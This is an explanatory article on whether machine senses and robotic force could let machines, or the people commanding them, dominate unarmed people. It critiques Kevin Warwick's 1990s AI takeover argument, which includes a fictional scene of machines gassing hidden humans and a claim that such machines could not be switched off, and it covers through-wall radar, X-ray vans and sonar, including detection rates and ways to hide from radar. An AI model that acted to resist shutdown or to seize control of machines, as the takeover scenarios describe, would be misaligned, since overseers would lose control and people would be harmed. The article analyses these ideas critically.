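# Machine senses and robotic force as a basis for dominance over unarmed people

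## The argument that better senses and stronger bodies let machines dominate people

Machine dominance over unarmed people is a hypothetical situation in which machines, or the people who command them, can find human beings and compel or harm them, and those human beings cannot effectively resist, hide or retaliate. The idea is plausible because machines can carry sensors for signals that no human sense registers, such as radar echoes and X-rays, as well as motors and weapons that make them faster, stronger or more expendable than a person. Writers on robotics and artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how far these abilities support the idea.

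In this definition, dominance has to last. A guard robot that corners a burglar has won one encounter, but it would have to keep winning to dominate anyone. An unarmed person is someone with no weapon and no means of detecting or disabling the machine. Soldiers who have surrendered count as unarmed.

### Warwick's argument

Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics (the study of communication and control in humans and machines) at the University of Reading in England, publicized this argument widely in the 1990s. He presented it to a British Association meeting in September 1995 (Connor, 1995, *Machines 'could take over planet'*) and at book length in *March of the Machines* (1997). The argument in his articles and interviews from those years has six premises.

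1. Humans dominate other species through intelligence. In *Come in humans, your time is up* (1997), Warwick ruled out power and speed as the explanation, because many animals outperform people in both.
2. Intelligence has to come with physical means. In an undated interview, Christopher's *Kevin Warwick*, he traced human dominance to intelligence "coupled with the power to do something about it".
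3. Machines can become more intelligent than people. A brain has little room to grow, while a network of machines can expand and can spread its decision-making over a wide area.
4. Machines can sense more than people can. Warwick's list in Salon's *Professor cyborg*, an interview of October 1999, took in ultrasound, ultraviolet, infrared, X-rays and gamma rays.
5. People will give machines physical means. A network without them could take over banking, share dealing and trade, and little else. The danger begins when states give intelligent networks what Warwick called "a military presence".
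6. People will not be able to withdraw those means. A country that switched off its military machines would expose itself to attack, and the internet is too large, and people depend on it too much, for anyone to turn it off.

Warwick concluded from these points that something more intelligent and more powerful than humans would most likely end up in charge of them. He added that people should not expect it to treat them kindly, given how humans treat less intelligent animals.

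Premises 1 and 3 rely on intelligence, premises 2, 5 and 6 on force, and only premise 4 on sensing. The conclusion depends on premise 3 but not on premise 4, since a machine with ordinary cameras, superior intelligence and command of a missile battery would still meet every other condition. Warwick's argument is therefore hard to use in support of the view that better senses and stronger bodies are enough by themselves. Owls see better than people in the dark and bears are stronger, but neither dominates people, and Warwick made the same point about power and speed. Turning a physical advantage into control takes intelligence, which may come from the machine or from a person who commands it. Warwick wrote mostly about the first case.

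His evidence for premise 3 was thin at the time. The Reading laboratory had built the Seven Dwarfs, small wheeled robots that learned to avoid obstacles and look for a recharging station, and Warwick acknowledged an enormous gulf between them and anything that could challenge humans. His predicted dates also varied. In 1995 he expected a computer to match some human thinking abilities within 50 years; in the Salon interview he expected machine brains to be roughly level with human ones in 20 to 30 years; the publisher's description of the 1997 book gave ten. In December 2000, Colton (2000) objected publicly on behalf of the committee of Britain's largest AI society, writing in *Cyborg off his Christmas tree* that most AI researchers did not share such predictions. Colton offered no survey to support this and did not dispute any particular premise, so the objection bears more on Warwick's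 standing as a spokesman for the field than on his reasoning.

Warwick discussed machine senses as a way that implants might make up for human shortcomings, whereas the dominance argument needs machines that use those senses against people. The Christian Science Monitor's *Microchip Under His Skin* quoted him in 1998 on the prospect of a person who could see by X-ray, ultraviolet, ultrasound and infrared through a link to a computer. In *Cyborg 1.0*, written for Wired in February 2000, he proposed feeding infrared signals into his own nervous system to find out whether he could learn to perceive warmth that way. Neither passage describes a machine using these senses to hunt someone.

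He wrote more about force, but seldom about its direct use against unarmed people. His main military example, in which both sides have machines, was a defence system that automatically answers an attack with missiles or pilotless fighter aircraft. He argued that if such a system were intelligent, it might fire first, especially against an enemy with an intelligent system of its own, and that the more intelligent system would win.

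The revised edition of the book, *In the Mind of the Machine* (1998), depicts machines ruling people in a chapter about the year 2050. *Re: MEDIA: Professor cyborg* (Fehlinger, 1999), a mailing list post, reproduces passages describing camps of human labourers whom the machines keep for work on rough terrain and in irregularly shaped places. A few "wild humans" survive, mostly underground, and the machines fill whole regions with poison gas to kill any who are there. This is a story and proves nothing, but even in it the machines still climb badly. They also use gas, which kills people without the machines having to find them, where better sensors might have let them find the survivors one at a time.

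### Sensors, actuators and autonomy

A robot of the same period is a physical example of premise 4. *The rise of robo sapiens* (Nelson, 1997) describes Victoria, a warehouse guard that Martin Smith's team at the University of East London had built. It had a metal skeleton 1.8 metres tall, two television cameras, two lasers for measuring distance, infrared detectors, and a small radar for detecting humans. The cameras are passive sensors, which detect energy already present. Thermal imagers, microphones and magnetometers (which measure magnetic fields) work the same way. The lasers and the radar are active sensors, which send out energy and detect what returns. An active sensor works in total darkness, but it also reveals its presence to anyone with a suitable receiver, which an unarmed person by definition does not have.

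Warwick's list of machine senses is less impressive than it sounds, because being able to detect a signal doesn't necessarily mean a machine can find a person with it. People radiate infrared as body heat, so a passive thermal imager can pick them out at night. But they give off practically no X-rays, so a machine needs its own X-ray source to find them that way. An ultrasonic sensor emits a pulse and measures the echo, and in air a wall reflects most of that pulse before it reaches anyone behind it.

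Finding a person also involves three separate tasks: detecting that someone is present, identifying who or what kind of person it is, and tracking them over time. Warwick's implant of August 1998 achieved all three. It was a transponder, a small device that answers a radio signal, and he carried it in his arm for nine days. *Cyber-humans* (Rudall, 1999) reported that sensors in the doorways recognised it and that the department's network could display his position on any of its screens. The conditions were very favourable, because Warwick had volunteered to carry the tag in a building that his own department had fitted with antennas. Colton remarked that a badge on his shirt would have had the same effect, but someone in hiding would take the badge off.

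An actuator is the part of a machine that moves or exerts force, such as a motor, rotor, arm, wheel or weapon mount. Nelson mentioned no arm or weapon on Victoria. A machine without either can detect an intruder and raise an alarm, but any force would have to come from the people who answer the alarm.

The more autonomous a machine is, the less is left for people to decide. With a remotely operated machine, a person steers and decides on any use of force. More autonomous machines find their own way or pick out a possible target, then wait for a person to approve the attack. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and strikes targets from sensor data without a further human decision. *Moths to the Flame* describes an extreme version in which people decide only whether to deploy a craft or begin a war, and machines do everything after that. The book argues that people would formally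 remain in control, since nothing would happen without that decision, but would have little control over what followed.

Writers use the term "autonomous weapon" differently, which can make old claims look stronger or weaker than they are. Andrew (1999), in *In the Mind of the Machine*, a review of Warwick's revised edition, called cruise missiles the best-known autonomous weapons. Under the definition above, a missile that flies itself to coordinates an officer chose is not autonomous, because a person selected the target.

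### Five steps, in a dark building

Suppose a person is hiding at night in an unlit office building and someone sends in a robot to stop them. The robot and whoever commands it have to complete five steps.

1. Detect. A thermal imager may show a warm shape behind a desk. A steel cabinet between the two would hide the person, and a warm photocopier might produce a false alarm.
2. Identify. The shape could be a burglar, a cleaner or a frightened child. Body heat does not settle the matter, and the right response depends on the answer.
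3. Reach. The person may have climbed a ladder or locked a door. If they move, the robot has to track them while it finds a route.
4. Compel or harm. The robot might block the exit, seize the person or fire a weapon. Without a suitable actuator it can do no more than watch and make a noise.
5. Sustain the operation. The battery runs down, the person's friends arrive, and there are other buildings and other nights. Someone has to recharge, repair and replace the robot.

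Better senses help most with detecting and identifying people, and better bodies help most with reaching and compelling them. The fifth step, which separates dominance from a single capture, depends on supply, repair and organisation, which neither radar nor a strong arm provides.

One impressive ability proves little, because a machine usually has to complete several steps. If it succeeded at each of the first four steps nine times in ten, and the steps were independent, it would complete all four in about 66 per cent of attempts (0.9 multiplied by itself four times). These figures are invented, and two things could make the true odds worse for the person in hiding. First, the machine can try again, and it may need to succeed only once. Second, an attacker who does not care whom the machine hurts can skip identification, or can skip detection too by filling the building with gas, as the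 machines do in Warwick's story.

### The early replies, and three contests

Andrew's review makes the most useful criticism of the argument as a whole, which is that Warwick mostly equated intelligence with the power to dominate. This comes close to making premise 1 true by definition: whatever dominates is intelligent, so intelligence explains dominance. Warwick later accepted that there was no commonly agreed definition of intelligence and proposed a measure with many dimensions, according to *Slaves of the machines* (2000), Times Higher Education's review of his next book. That measure makes the argument harder to keep circular, but it leaves open which dimensions a machine would need to rule anybody.

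Andrew also thought that Warwick had made the wrong comparison, because a single human brain would not have to face a machine alone. He thought the fair comparison was between a breakaway faction of machines and human brains working with loyal machines, and this made a takeover "rather less likely". His objection shows that claims about machines overpowering humans can refer to at least three contests, and that evidence from one may have little bearing on another.

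Sensing and force matter most when someone faces the robot in the office building with no equipment, because that person can rely only on walls, stairs, distance and wits. Even if the robot won decisively, cornering an unarmed burglar would not show that robots could overpower humanity, which has radars, jammers and armies.

The contest between a machine and an equipped person is much less one-sided. Warwick himself later connected wearable sonar sensors to an implant in his arm. He told The Irish Times' *Where man and machine will meet* that he needed six weeks to learn to recognise the electrical pulses reliably, and could then navigate by ultrasound. He moved about his laboratory blindfolded without bumping into things. People can also close such gaps without surgery, by carrying a thermal imager or sending a machine of their own.

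V. I. Medvedev and A. A. Aldasheva had this kind of equality in mind when they answered Warwick in the journal *Human Physiology* in 2000. They regarded machines as extensions of human organs and argued that if some machines rebelled, people could turn others against them. They added that people would program AI systems to share human aims, and that an occasional failure would be no stranger than a human maniac. Their reply works for people who have machines under their control and time to use them, but not for the person in the office building, who has neither. It also does not explain why a fault that made some machines rebel would leave others of the same design unaffected. The comparison with a maniac is even weaker, because Warwick had said in 1995 that machines would be able to copy themselves, which no maniac can do. Later accounts of AI takeover focus more on how an AI system might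 gain command of many robots at once.

People with machines can also fight people without them. John Durant, who reviewed *March of the Machines* in the *New Statesman* in April 1997, complained that Warwick wrote about computers as if they had human motives. He called present-day computers "expressions of our power" and said that people use them, not the other way around. This has some force as an answer to the idea of a robot rebellion, but Durant's "our" includes both the person who sends the robot into the building and the person who hides from it, and only the sender gains power. If machines are expressions of human power, they can give some people power over others. Andrew also saw this danger, and listed the use of machines in human conflicts among the harms that could occur without a takeover.

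This last contest requires far less than Warwick assumed. Premise 3 can be false, because the commanders supply the intelligence, and the machines need not disobey anyone. They only have to make it cheaper or safer for one group to find and coerce another. In an AI-enabled coup, for example, a small group seizes a state using machines to do work that once required soldiers. The person in hiding then also has a human opponent who, unlike the robot, may be open to threats, bargaining or pity.

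## Police radar that detects people through walls

Through-wall radar sends radio waves into a building and detects people inside from the echoes. US officers used it in Wichita, Kansas, while looking for Steven Denson, a convicted armed robber who had left prison and stopped reporting to his probation officer. They traced him to a house through a utility account in his name and arrived at about 8.30 on a winter weekday morning with a warrant for his arrest. The radar detected someone inside. The officers went in and found Denson, along with guns that his conviction barred him from possessing.

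Gorsuch (2014) gave this account in *United States v. Denson*, writing for three judges of the federal appeals court that covers Kansas. He described the device only as a handheld Doppler radar. Heath identified it as a Range-R, and its user as Josh Moff, a deputy US marshal on a fugitive task force, in *New police radars can 'see' inside homes*, a USA Today report of January 2015. The user holds a Range-R against the wall, much like a stud finder. Its display shows whether something is moving on the other side and how far away it is, but gives no picture.

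The radar detected a person but could not identify who it was. A second resident of the house was also wanted on a warrant, and the reading could have come from either of them. Other evidence pointed to Denson. He held the utility account, and the officers knew of no other address for him. He had reported no recent earnings, so he was probably not at work, and a man in hiding is more likely than most to stay indoors. The electricity meter was also running fast. The judges thought these facts together made it reasonably probable that he was at home, which was all the law required. Denson accepted that the officers had learned these facts independently of the radar, so the court upheld the entry without deciding whether the scan was legal. It warned, however, that using such a device without a search warrant raised "grave" constitutional questions.

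Denson also argued that the search that found his guns was unlawful. Officers making an arrest in a home may look quickly for other people who might attack them, but the radar had suggested that only one person was there. Gorsuch agreed that a scan could remove the justification for such a search, because officers may not guard against a danger they know does not exist. But nobody had told the court how far into the house the radar could reach, or whether it could tell one person from several. The judges could not say that the radar had ruled out a second person, and upheld the conviction.

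The government thus benefited from the court's ignorance of the government's device. *Judge Gorsuch on arrrest warrants and Doppler radar devices*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, asked whether that ignorance should have counted against the government instead, but tentatively agreed with the court's decision. A defendant may not even learn that there was a scan to challenge. According to Heath, Moff's report left out the radar and mentioned only that officers had developed "reasonable suspicion" that Denson was in the house.

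### Kyllo and the privacy of the home

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and the main authority on how it applies to scanning a home from outside is the Supreme Court's *Kyllo v. United States* (2001). Federal agents suspected Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana under powerful lamps at his home in Florence, Oregon. At 3.20 one morning in January 1992, two of them aimed a thermal imager at the building from a parked car. The imager, a passive sensor, showed that the garage roof and a side wall were hotter than the rest of the house. It could not see through the walls and did not show any people. A judge issued a search warrant based partly on the scan, and agents found more than 100 plants.

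The court held, by five votes to four, that the scan was a search. Under its ruling, a search is presumed unreasonable if the government, without a warrant, uses a device "not in general public use" to learn details of a home that it could previously have learned only by going inside. The government had argued that the imager measured only heat that had already reached the outside of the house. Justice Antonin Scalia replied for the majority that the same reasoning would allow the police to point a powerful microphone at a house, since a microphone also picks up only sound that has left the house.

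The case for applying the rule to radar is strong. Scalia wrote that the rule had to take account of more advanced systems, and a footnote listed several that the Justice Department was supporting, including a "Radar Flashlight" for finding people behind interior walls. A person's presence is also more private than the temperature of a garage roof. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the four dissenters, would have permitted the thermal scan because the heat had left the house, but he distinguished it from surveillance that reaches through a wall, so a radar scan would be hard to defend even on the dissenters' reasoning. A Volokh Conspiracy post argued that the scan in Denson's case had to be a search under *Kyllo*, though it might arguably have been a reasonable one.

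Still, the footnote was not a ruling on radar, and the Denson court postponed the question. Emergencies are also an exception, because police trying to free a hostage may have no time to get a warrant. Years before the Wichita arrest, the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm, advised in *Through-the-Wall Surveillance* (2007) that officers serving a high-risk warrant at a known address would normally have time to get a search warrant and would need one to use the radar. The Marshals Service is part of the same department, and its deputy had only an arrest warrant.

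The words "general public use" could weaken the protection over time. Stevens pointed out that anyone could already rent a thermal imager from half a dozen national companies, and he thought it perverse for a privacy rule to lapse as intrusive equipment became more common. Radar is less affected for now. The National Institute of Justice's *Devices and Locations for the Operation of Through the Wall Sensors (TWS)* (2013), a request for permission to test the devices, noted that federal rules restricted them to law enforcement, emergency services and training. Wi-Fi routers are already in general public use, and if police ever used one to find people, a court might have to decide whether that matters.

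The protection is also weak for someone in hiding because it applies mainly after the search, when a judge decides what evidence a prosecutor may use. This can deter police who want convictions, but it does little to deter a force that does not intend to put anyone on trial.

### How the radar works

The wall reflects some of the radar's waves and absorbs others. The rest spread through the room and bounce off the furniture and the people. The echoes lose about the same share of their energy crossing back through the wall as the waves lost on the way in. They are very faint by the time they reach the receiver, while the echo from the front of the wall is strong.

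Movement makes it possible to separate the person from everything else. When someone walks towards the radar, each wave has a slightly shorter trip than the one before, so the echoes arrive closer together and their frequency rises. When the person walks away, it falls. This is the Doppler effect, and the change in frequency is

Δf = 2v/λ

where v is the person's speed towards or away from the radar and λ is the wavelength. The 2 is there because the wave makes the trip in both directions. With a wavelength of 10 centimetres, someone approaching at 1 metre per second shifts the echo by 20 hertz, or 20 cycles per second. A wall or a chair does not shift it at all.

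Breathing produces a much smaller shift. If the chest moves at 4 millimetres per second, the formula gives 0.08 hertz on a signal of 3 billion hertz. This movement is easier to measure as a change in the timing of the returning wave. When the chest rises by 5 millimetres, the round trip shortens by 10 millimetres, a tenth of the wavelength, so the wave returns a tenth of a cycle earlier. The radar searches for an echo whose timing moves back and forth at the rate of a person's breathing.

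How much detail the radar can show depends on two other quantities. The first is range resolution, the smallest difference in distance at which it can separate two objects:

ΔR = c/(2B)

Here c is the speed of light and B is the bandwidth, the span of frequencies the radar transmits. A signal with bandwidth B can be compressed into a pulse lasting about 1/B seconds, and two echoes blur together if they arrive closer in time than that. Because the signal travels out and back, an extra metre of distance delays an echo by the time light takes to travel two metres.

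The second is angular resolution, the smallest angle at which the radar can tell apart two objects side by side. It is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna, λ/D, in radians (a radian is about 57 degrees). A wider antenna gives a finer view. Longer waves pass through walls more easily but give a coarser view, so designers have to compromise.

### A worked example from Lincoln Laboratory

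In 2011, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a military research centre in Massachusetts, presented a through-wall radar much larger than the Range-R. The MIT News article *Seeing through walls* described an antenna array about 8.5 feet (2.6 metres) long, intended for a vehicle, with a range of up to 60 feet (18 metres). The laboratory's own paper, *Through-Wall Imaging Radar* (Peabody, Charvat and colleagues, 2012), instead gives a length of about 2.25 metres and an estimated maximum range of 20 metres through 20 centimetres of solid concrete.

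The radar swept from 2 to 4 gigahertz. Dividing the speed of light by twice that 2-gigahertz bandwidth gives a range resolution of 7.5 centimetres, which is less than the depth of a human chest. The wavelength at the middle of the sweep was 10 centimetres. Dividing that by the antenna's 2.6-metre length gives an angular resolution of about 2 degrees, or about 70 centimetres at a distance of 18 metres.

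Peabody and colleagues estimated a finer resolution, 45 centimetres at 20 metres. The rough formula assumes that only one leg of the signal's trip varies, but their radar switched among different pairs of transmitting and receiving antennas, so both the outward and return paths changed. That doubles the differences in path length and halves the blur. With the laboratory's figure of 2.25 metres for the length, the calculation is 0.1 × 20 / (2 × 2.25), or 0.44 metres. Two people shoulder to shoulder at that distance might still appear as one.

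The same arithmetic shows why a handheld radar gives so little detail. The device in Denson's case was about 10 inches (25 centimetres) long. At a wavelength of 10 centimetres, an antenna that wide would have an angular resolution of 0.4 radians, or 4 metres at a distance of 10 metres. That is as wide as many rooms, so a handheld device can measure distance far more usefully than direction.

Concrete was a severe obstacle even for the larger radar. Peabody and colleagues allowed for a loss of 90 decibels as the signal crossed a 20-centimetre wall twice, which would leave a billionth of its power. (MIT News reported that 0.0025 per cent of the signal was left, which makes sense for the wave's amplitude but not its power.) Gregory Charvat, who led the project, said that amplifiers could make up for this loss cheaply, and that speed, resolution and range had been harder to achieve. An earlier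 version that moved an antenna along a rail took about 20 minutes to gather the data for an image, according to Ralston, Charvat and Peabody in *Real-time Through-wall Imaging*. The new one produced 10.8 images a second.

The team removed the wall from the image in two ways. The radar transmitted a constantly rising frequency, so echoes from more distant objects lagged further behind it in frequency, and the radar converted that lag into a tone. In Charvat's illustration, a wall 20 feet away might produce a tone of 20 kilohertz and a person at 30 feet a tone of 30 kilohertz. A filter blocked the wall's tone before it could swamp the receiver. A computer then subtracted an earlier image from each new one, which removed the furniture and left whatever had moved.

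Peabody and colleagues tested the radar 6 metres from a wall, with people about 10 metres from the radar. Through 10 centimetres of concrete, it located people who were standing still, even if they held their breath, because a standing person always sways slightly. It could not locate people who sat down and held their breath. Through 20 centimetres, it reliably found only people who were walking. It sometimes found a person standing still, but only when the computer compared each image with one taken ten frames earlier, nearly a second before, so that the body had time to move measurably.

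These were good results for 2012, but the laboratory had built the walls for the purpose, and the test on a real building was still to come. The 20-metre range was calculated by allowing for electronic noise and the wall but not for clutter, the unwanted echoes from other nearby objects.

### Recovering the shape of a body

The Lincoln radar's screen showed people as blobs seen from above, and Charvat said operators needed a lot of extra training to interpret them. A neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, can do part of that interpretation. RF-Pose, which researchers at MIT announced in 2018, estimated the positions of a person's head, limbs and joints from radio echoes.

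The researchers recorded people with a camera and a radio at the same time, and existing software marked the joints in each video frame. The network then adjusted its calculations until it could put the joints in the same places using only the radio data. Because a camera cannot film through a wall, the training examples all came from people in plain view. Once trained, the network no longer needed the camera, and it still worked through a wall. Biometric Update, a trade publication on identification technology, described the output as low-fidelity bubble images and stick figures, and said such a system might be able to recognise people by their walk.

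That would let radar identify people as well as detect them, but commercial products are well behind laboratory research. None of the three makers of through-wall sensors that Biometric Update examined claimed that its products could identify a person behind a wall.

RF-Pose transmitted wide frequency sweeps, as the Lincoln radar did. An ordinary Wi-Fi router is a more attractive source because most homes have one, but its signal gives the network less information. Wi-Fi channels are commonly between 20 and 160 megahertz wide. The range resolution is 7.5 metres for the narrowest of these and a little under 1 metre for the widest, so distance alone cannot separate an arm from a chest. The network has to rely on how a body disturbs the whole pattern of reflections in the room and on what it has learned about how bodies are built, so the stick figure it draws is partly a measurement and partly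 an informed guess.

A neural network trained in one office learns how signals bounce off that office's walls and desks as well as off people, so its accuracy drops in another building or after someone moves the router. High accuracy in a familiar room is good evidence that radio signals carry information about posture, but weaker evidence that police could use the method on a stranger's house, where they couldn't collect training data beforehand.

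### Devices in use

Handheld devices came to police from the military. The American Forces Press Service's *New Device Will Sense Through Concrete Walls* (2006) announced the Radar Scope, a device costing about $1,000 that the Pentagon's research agency had developed for troops searching buildings in Iraq. It was supposed to detect breathing through a foot of concrete and up to 50 feet into the room beyond. The Range-R cost police about $6,000. Heath reported that the manufacturer estimated it had sold about 200 of them to 50 law enforcement agencies. The Marshals Service had been buying radars since 2012 and had spent at least $180,000, enough for about 30 Range-Rs.

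Police have a serious reason to want this kind of radar. The National Institute of Justice described the death of a Kansas sheriff who was searching a house for a man in January 2005. Two people at the scene had said the man was not there, but he came out of hiding and shot the sheriff. A radar might have warned the sheriff that someone was inside, though it could not have shown him the man's revolver.

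The most useful evidence on how well these devices work comes from *Through-the-Wall Sensors (TTWS) for Law Enforcement* (Huffman, Hayes and Ericson, 2014), which reports tests of four of them done for the same institute. The four were the Range-R, two models of the Israeli-made Xaver radar, and ASTIR, a prototype designed to work at a distance from the wall. The table gives their results at two outside walls of a house, one faced with brick and the other with wood siding.

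| Device and position | Trials | Moving person detected | Still person detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range-R at brick wall | 30 | 100% | 50% |
| Range-R at wooden wall | 15 | 100% | 67% |
| Xaver 100 at brick wall | 30 | 83% | 33% |
| Xaver 100 at wooden wall | 15 | 67% | 44% |
| Xaver 400 at brick wall | 31 | 92% | 89% |
| Xaver 400 at wooden wall | 15 | 100% | 100% |
| Xaver 400, 12 m from brick wall | 30 | 33% | 28% |
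| ASTIR, 12 m from brick wall | 10 | 50% | 17% |
| ASTIR, 30 m from brick wall | 10 | 75% | 83% |

The Range-R found every moving person and missed half of those who stood still behind brick. It took an average of 14 seconds to find someone there, a long time for an officer to stand next to a house that may contain a gunman. Moving the Xaver 400 back to a safer 12 metres cut its detection rate by two thirds. ASTIR appeared to do better from 30 metres than from 12. Huffman and colleagues suggested that its signal may have had a more direct path through the windows, but with ten trials at each distance, chance could account for some of the difference. The percentages cover only trials with a person behind the wall, so they do not show how often a device would report someone in an empty room.

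The US Department of Homeland Security has since paid MaXentric to develop a newer radar, DePLife (Detection of Presence of Life). The U.S. Fire Administration's *DHS Science and Technology Directorate Helps Responders See Through Walls with DePLife* (2023) reported that a prototype could detect people standing, walking or lying down and could count them. Police1, a news site for police, described the trial, held in October 2022 at the company's premises in California. Eight law enforcement officers and a firefighter used the radar on a test wall, first with nobody behind it and then with three people, and it detected all three at once. It worked better through interior walls than exterior ones.

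A second trial followed in September 2023. In June 2025 Homeland Security announced further tests, in which software corrected for the radar's own movement. The radar detects millimetres of movement, so without this correction its own shaking would register as a person's breath. According to Biometric Update, the correction should allow the radar to work in a trembling hand or on a drone.

DePLife is now on the market. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which is helping to upgrade it, reported that Homeland Security had finished developing it, that several city and county agencies had bought it, and that the FBI had evaluated it and was buying units. The accounts of the trials come from the programme and include no error rates that can be compared with those Huffman and colleagues reported, so it is hard to tell how much better DePLife is than the Range-R.

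### Hiding from radar

Metal is the best protection against through-wall radar, because radio waves do not pass through a solid sheet of it. The National Institute of Justice warned in 2007 that metal walls and foil-backed insulation could block the view. Users found that DePLife, a later device, was also ineffective against metal or foil, according to the Potomac Officers Club's *DHS Working on Radar Technology to Identify People Trapped Behind Obstructions*. Techbeat (2014), a law enforcement technology magazine, reported that steel reinforcing bars, chicken wire and water pipes can interfere too, and advised officers to take readings at several points along a wall.

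A person who knows about the radar could try to hide from it by sitting very still behind a large metal appliance. But an unarmed person cannot tell when a scan has begun, so they would have to stay still the whole time, and nobody can hold their breath for long. The officers can wait, move along the wall and try again. If the Range-R has an even chance of finding a motionless person behind brick, and each attempt is independent, at least one of three attempts would succeed 87.5 per cent of the time. In practice the chance may be lower, because the same pipe or cabinet could interfere with all three.

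Two people close together can show up on the radar as one, and echoes off a side wall can make an extra person appear. Huffman and colleagues recorded one such "ghost" beside a real target on the Xaver 400. The National Institute of Justice pointed out that a cheap device that reports only movement may be responding to a dog.

None of these radars can show what a person intends. A sharper image might show a raised arm, but the person could be surrendering or about to throw a knife. The institute noted in 2007 that each dot in a through-wall image covered at least an inch of the target, which made a mobile phone hard to distinguish from a handgun. The officers outside have to judge intent from other evidence, then decide whether to go in.

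## X-ray vans, sonar and a disputed heartbeat detector

X-ray scanners and sonar are active sensors, like police radar, while a magnetometer is passive. People have no useful version of any of these senses. The advantage each one gives a machine depends largely on distance, because every signal weakens as it travels, some much faster than others.

### X-ray vans in New York

The New York Police Department has vans that can X-ray a parked car as they drive past it. American Science and Engineering, a Massachusetts company, designed the Z Backscatter Van to look like an ordinary delivery van and sold it to armies and border agencies for finding bombs, drugs and stowaways. The New York police paid about $729,000 to $825,000 for each van.

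Most of what the public knows about the New York vans comes from a dispute over records. In 2012 Michael Grabell, a reporter at the non-profit news organisation ProPublica, asked the police department for its policies on the vans, reports on past deployments and any tests of the radiation dose. The department refused and Grabell sued. A trial judge largely sided with him in December 2014. An appeals court reversed most of that decision in May 2016 because it accepted that the details could help terrorists avoid the vans. It still ordered the department to release tests of radiation and other health effects.

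William Bratton, then the police commissioner, had said in 2015 that officers did not use the vans to look for weapons on people. The ruling left outsiders few ways to check this or learn how often a van had found anything, though the physics of the scanner is much better documented.

The scanner relies on Compton scattering. An X-ray photon, a single packet of radiation, hits an electron, gives it some energy and flies off in a new direction with a longer wavelength:

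λ′ − λ = (h/mc)(1 − cos θ)

Here λ and λ′ are the wavelengths before and after the collision, θ is the angle through which the photon turns, and h/mc is a constant, about 0.0024 nanometres. A longer wavelength means less energy. A photon that starts with 100,000 electronvolts and bounces straight back keeps about 72,000, which a detector in the van can easily register.

Flesh, drugs and plastic explosives consist mostly of light elements such as carbon and oxygen, which scatter many of these photons back and look bright in the image. Steel absorbs more of them and looks dark. Someone hiding behind the thin metal of a van's side panel therefore appears as a pale figure, and a pistol on their body as a dark shape. The image has too little detail to show a face, so the scanner can't identify the person.

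The police van carries its X-ray source and detectors on the same side of the target, whereas a hospital machine puts the patient between them. A spinning wheel with slits lets through one thin beam at a time, which sweeps up and down while the van drives forward. The beam strikes only one spot at any moment, so any X-rays the detectors catch must have come from that spot, and a computer builds the picture spot by spot.

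### Why the van has to get close

The scattered photons travel in all directions, so the detectors catch fewer of them from farther away. If the photons scatter evenly, a detector of one square metre catches about 3.5 per cent of them at a distance of 1.5 metres and 0.035 per cent at 15 metres. The operator could compensate with a stronger beam, but that would increase the dose.

The manufacturer said a normal pass at 1.5 metres gave a dose below 0.1 microsievert, roughly what an American receives from natural sources in 20 minutes. To collect as many photons from each spot at 150 metres, the beam would have to deliver up to 10,000 times as much, or 1 millisievert, the usual recommended annual limit for a member of the public. The beam would also have to be 100 times narrower to show the same detail, so the X-ray tube would need about 100 million times the output. Air would increase the required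 output further, because it absorbs or scatters half of these photons about every 37 metres.

A single pass by an X-ray van at normal range poses a very small health risk. The main objection is that the people in a scanned car, who may include children and pregnant women, have not agreed to it and cannot tell how often they have been scanned. An attacker who did not care about his victims' health could ignore the dose limit, but he would still need the X-ray tube.

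Thick walls stop the scanner too. At 100,000 electronvolts, fewer than one photon in a million would cross 20 centimetres of concrete and return. The Lincoln Laboratory radar coped with a far greater loss because amplifiers could strengthen a faint radio echo, but no amplifier can replace X-ray photons that never reach the detector. The wall itself would also scatter many photons. The scanner is therefore a real threat to people in parked vans but almost no threat to people in basements.

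### Sonar in water and in air

Sonar sends out a pulse of sound and times the echo. The distance to the object is

d = ct/2

where c is the speed of sound and t is the time the pulse takes to go out and back. Sound travels at about 1,500 metres per second in seawater, so an echo that returns after two thirds of a second has come from 500 metres away. A row of receivers can also work out its direction, because the echo reaches some of them slightly before others.

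Ports and naval bases use sonar to watch for divers. Manufacturers generally advertise ranges between several hundred metres and about a kilometre for a single diver. These figures are for good conditions, and the range can be considerably shorter in a shallow harbour, where sound bounces between the surface and the bottom. A diver's flesh is mostly water and reflects little sound. The air in the lungs and the exhaled bubbles reflect much more, so a diver with a rebreather, which recycles breath and releases few bubbles, is harder to detect. Seals and large fish can trigger false alarms.

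Much longer ranges are possible when a sonar operator only listens. A single underwater microphone can pick up large whales from about 100 kilometres away, according to *Wieloryby zachowują się tak, jakby prawa fizyki ich nie obowiązywały* (2026), an article on the Polish technology site Chip.pl. But these whales make extremely loud calls at very low frequencies, typically around 20 hertz. At 20 hertz, the wavelength in water is 75 metres, and a wave that long passes a diver with hardly any echo. Sonar that has to find a silent person needs wavelengths of a few centimetres or less, which water absorbs more quickly.

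Even whales are sometimes hard to locate by sound. When one calls near the surface, some of the sound goes straight to the microphone and some bounces off the surface first. The two overlap, which can shift the strongest part of the recorded signal. Chip.pl reported that John Spiesberger of the University of Pennsylvania obtained apparent sound speeds of up to 3,000 metres per second because of this overlap, double the true value. Echoes from a diver near the surface also take more than one path, which can make the diver's position less certain.

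Sonar is far less useful against people on land. Friction and heat flow in a gas drain energy from a sound wave, and the loss increases steeply with frequency. At 40 kilohertz, a common frequency for ultrasonic sensors, air absorbs about 1.3 decibels per metre and seawater only about 10 decibels per kilometre. For a person 10 metres from the sensor, the air removes 26 decibels over the round trip and leaves about one part in 400 of the energy. At 50 metres it removes 130 decibels and leaves one part in 10 trillion. These figures exclude the spreading of the sound, which weakens the echo further.

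A lower frequency would carry farther, but below about 20 kilohertz many people would hear the pulse and know something was looking for them. Trees, walls and the ground would also return echoes. A robot can use ultrasound to avoid a chair or stop in front of a person, but not to search a hillside.

### The airman in the mountains

The longest recently claimed range for detecting a human body is about 40 miles (64 kilometres), and the supposed signal was a heartbeat. In early April 2026 an American F-15E fighter jet went down in southern Iran. Rescuers reached the pilot within hours, but the weapons systems officer had landed miles away with serious injuries. He climbed into the mountains and hid in a crevice while thousands of Iranians searched for him, encouraged by a reward that the Miami Herald put at $60,000. US forces flew him out almost two days after the crash.

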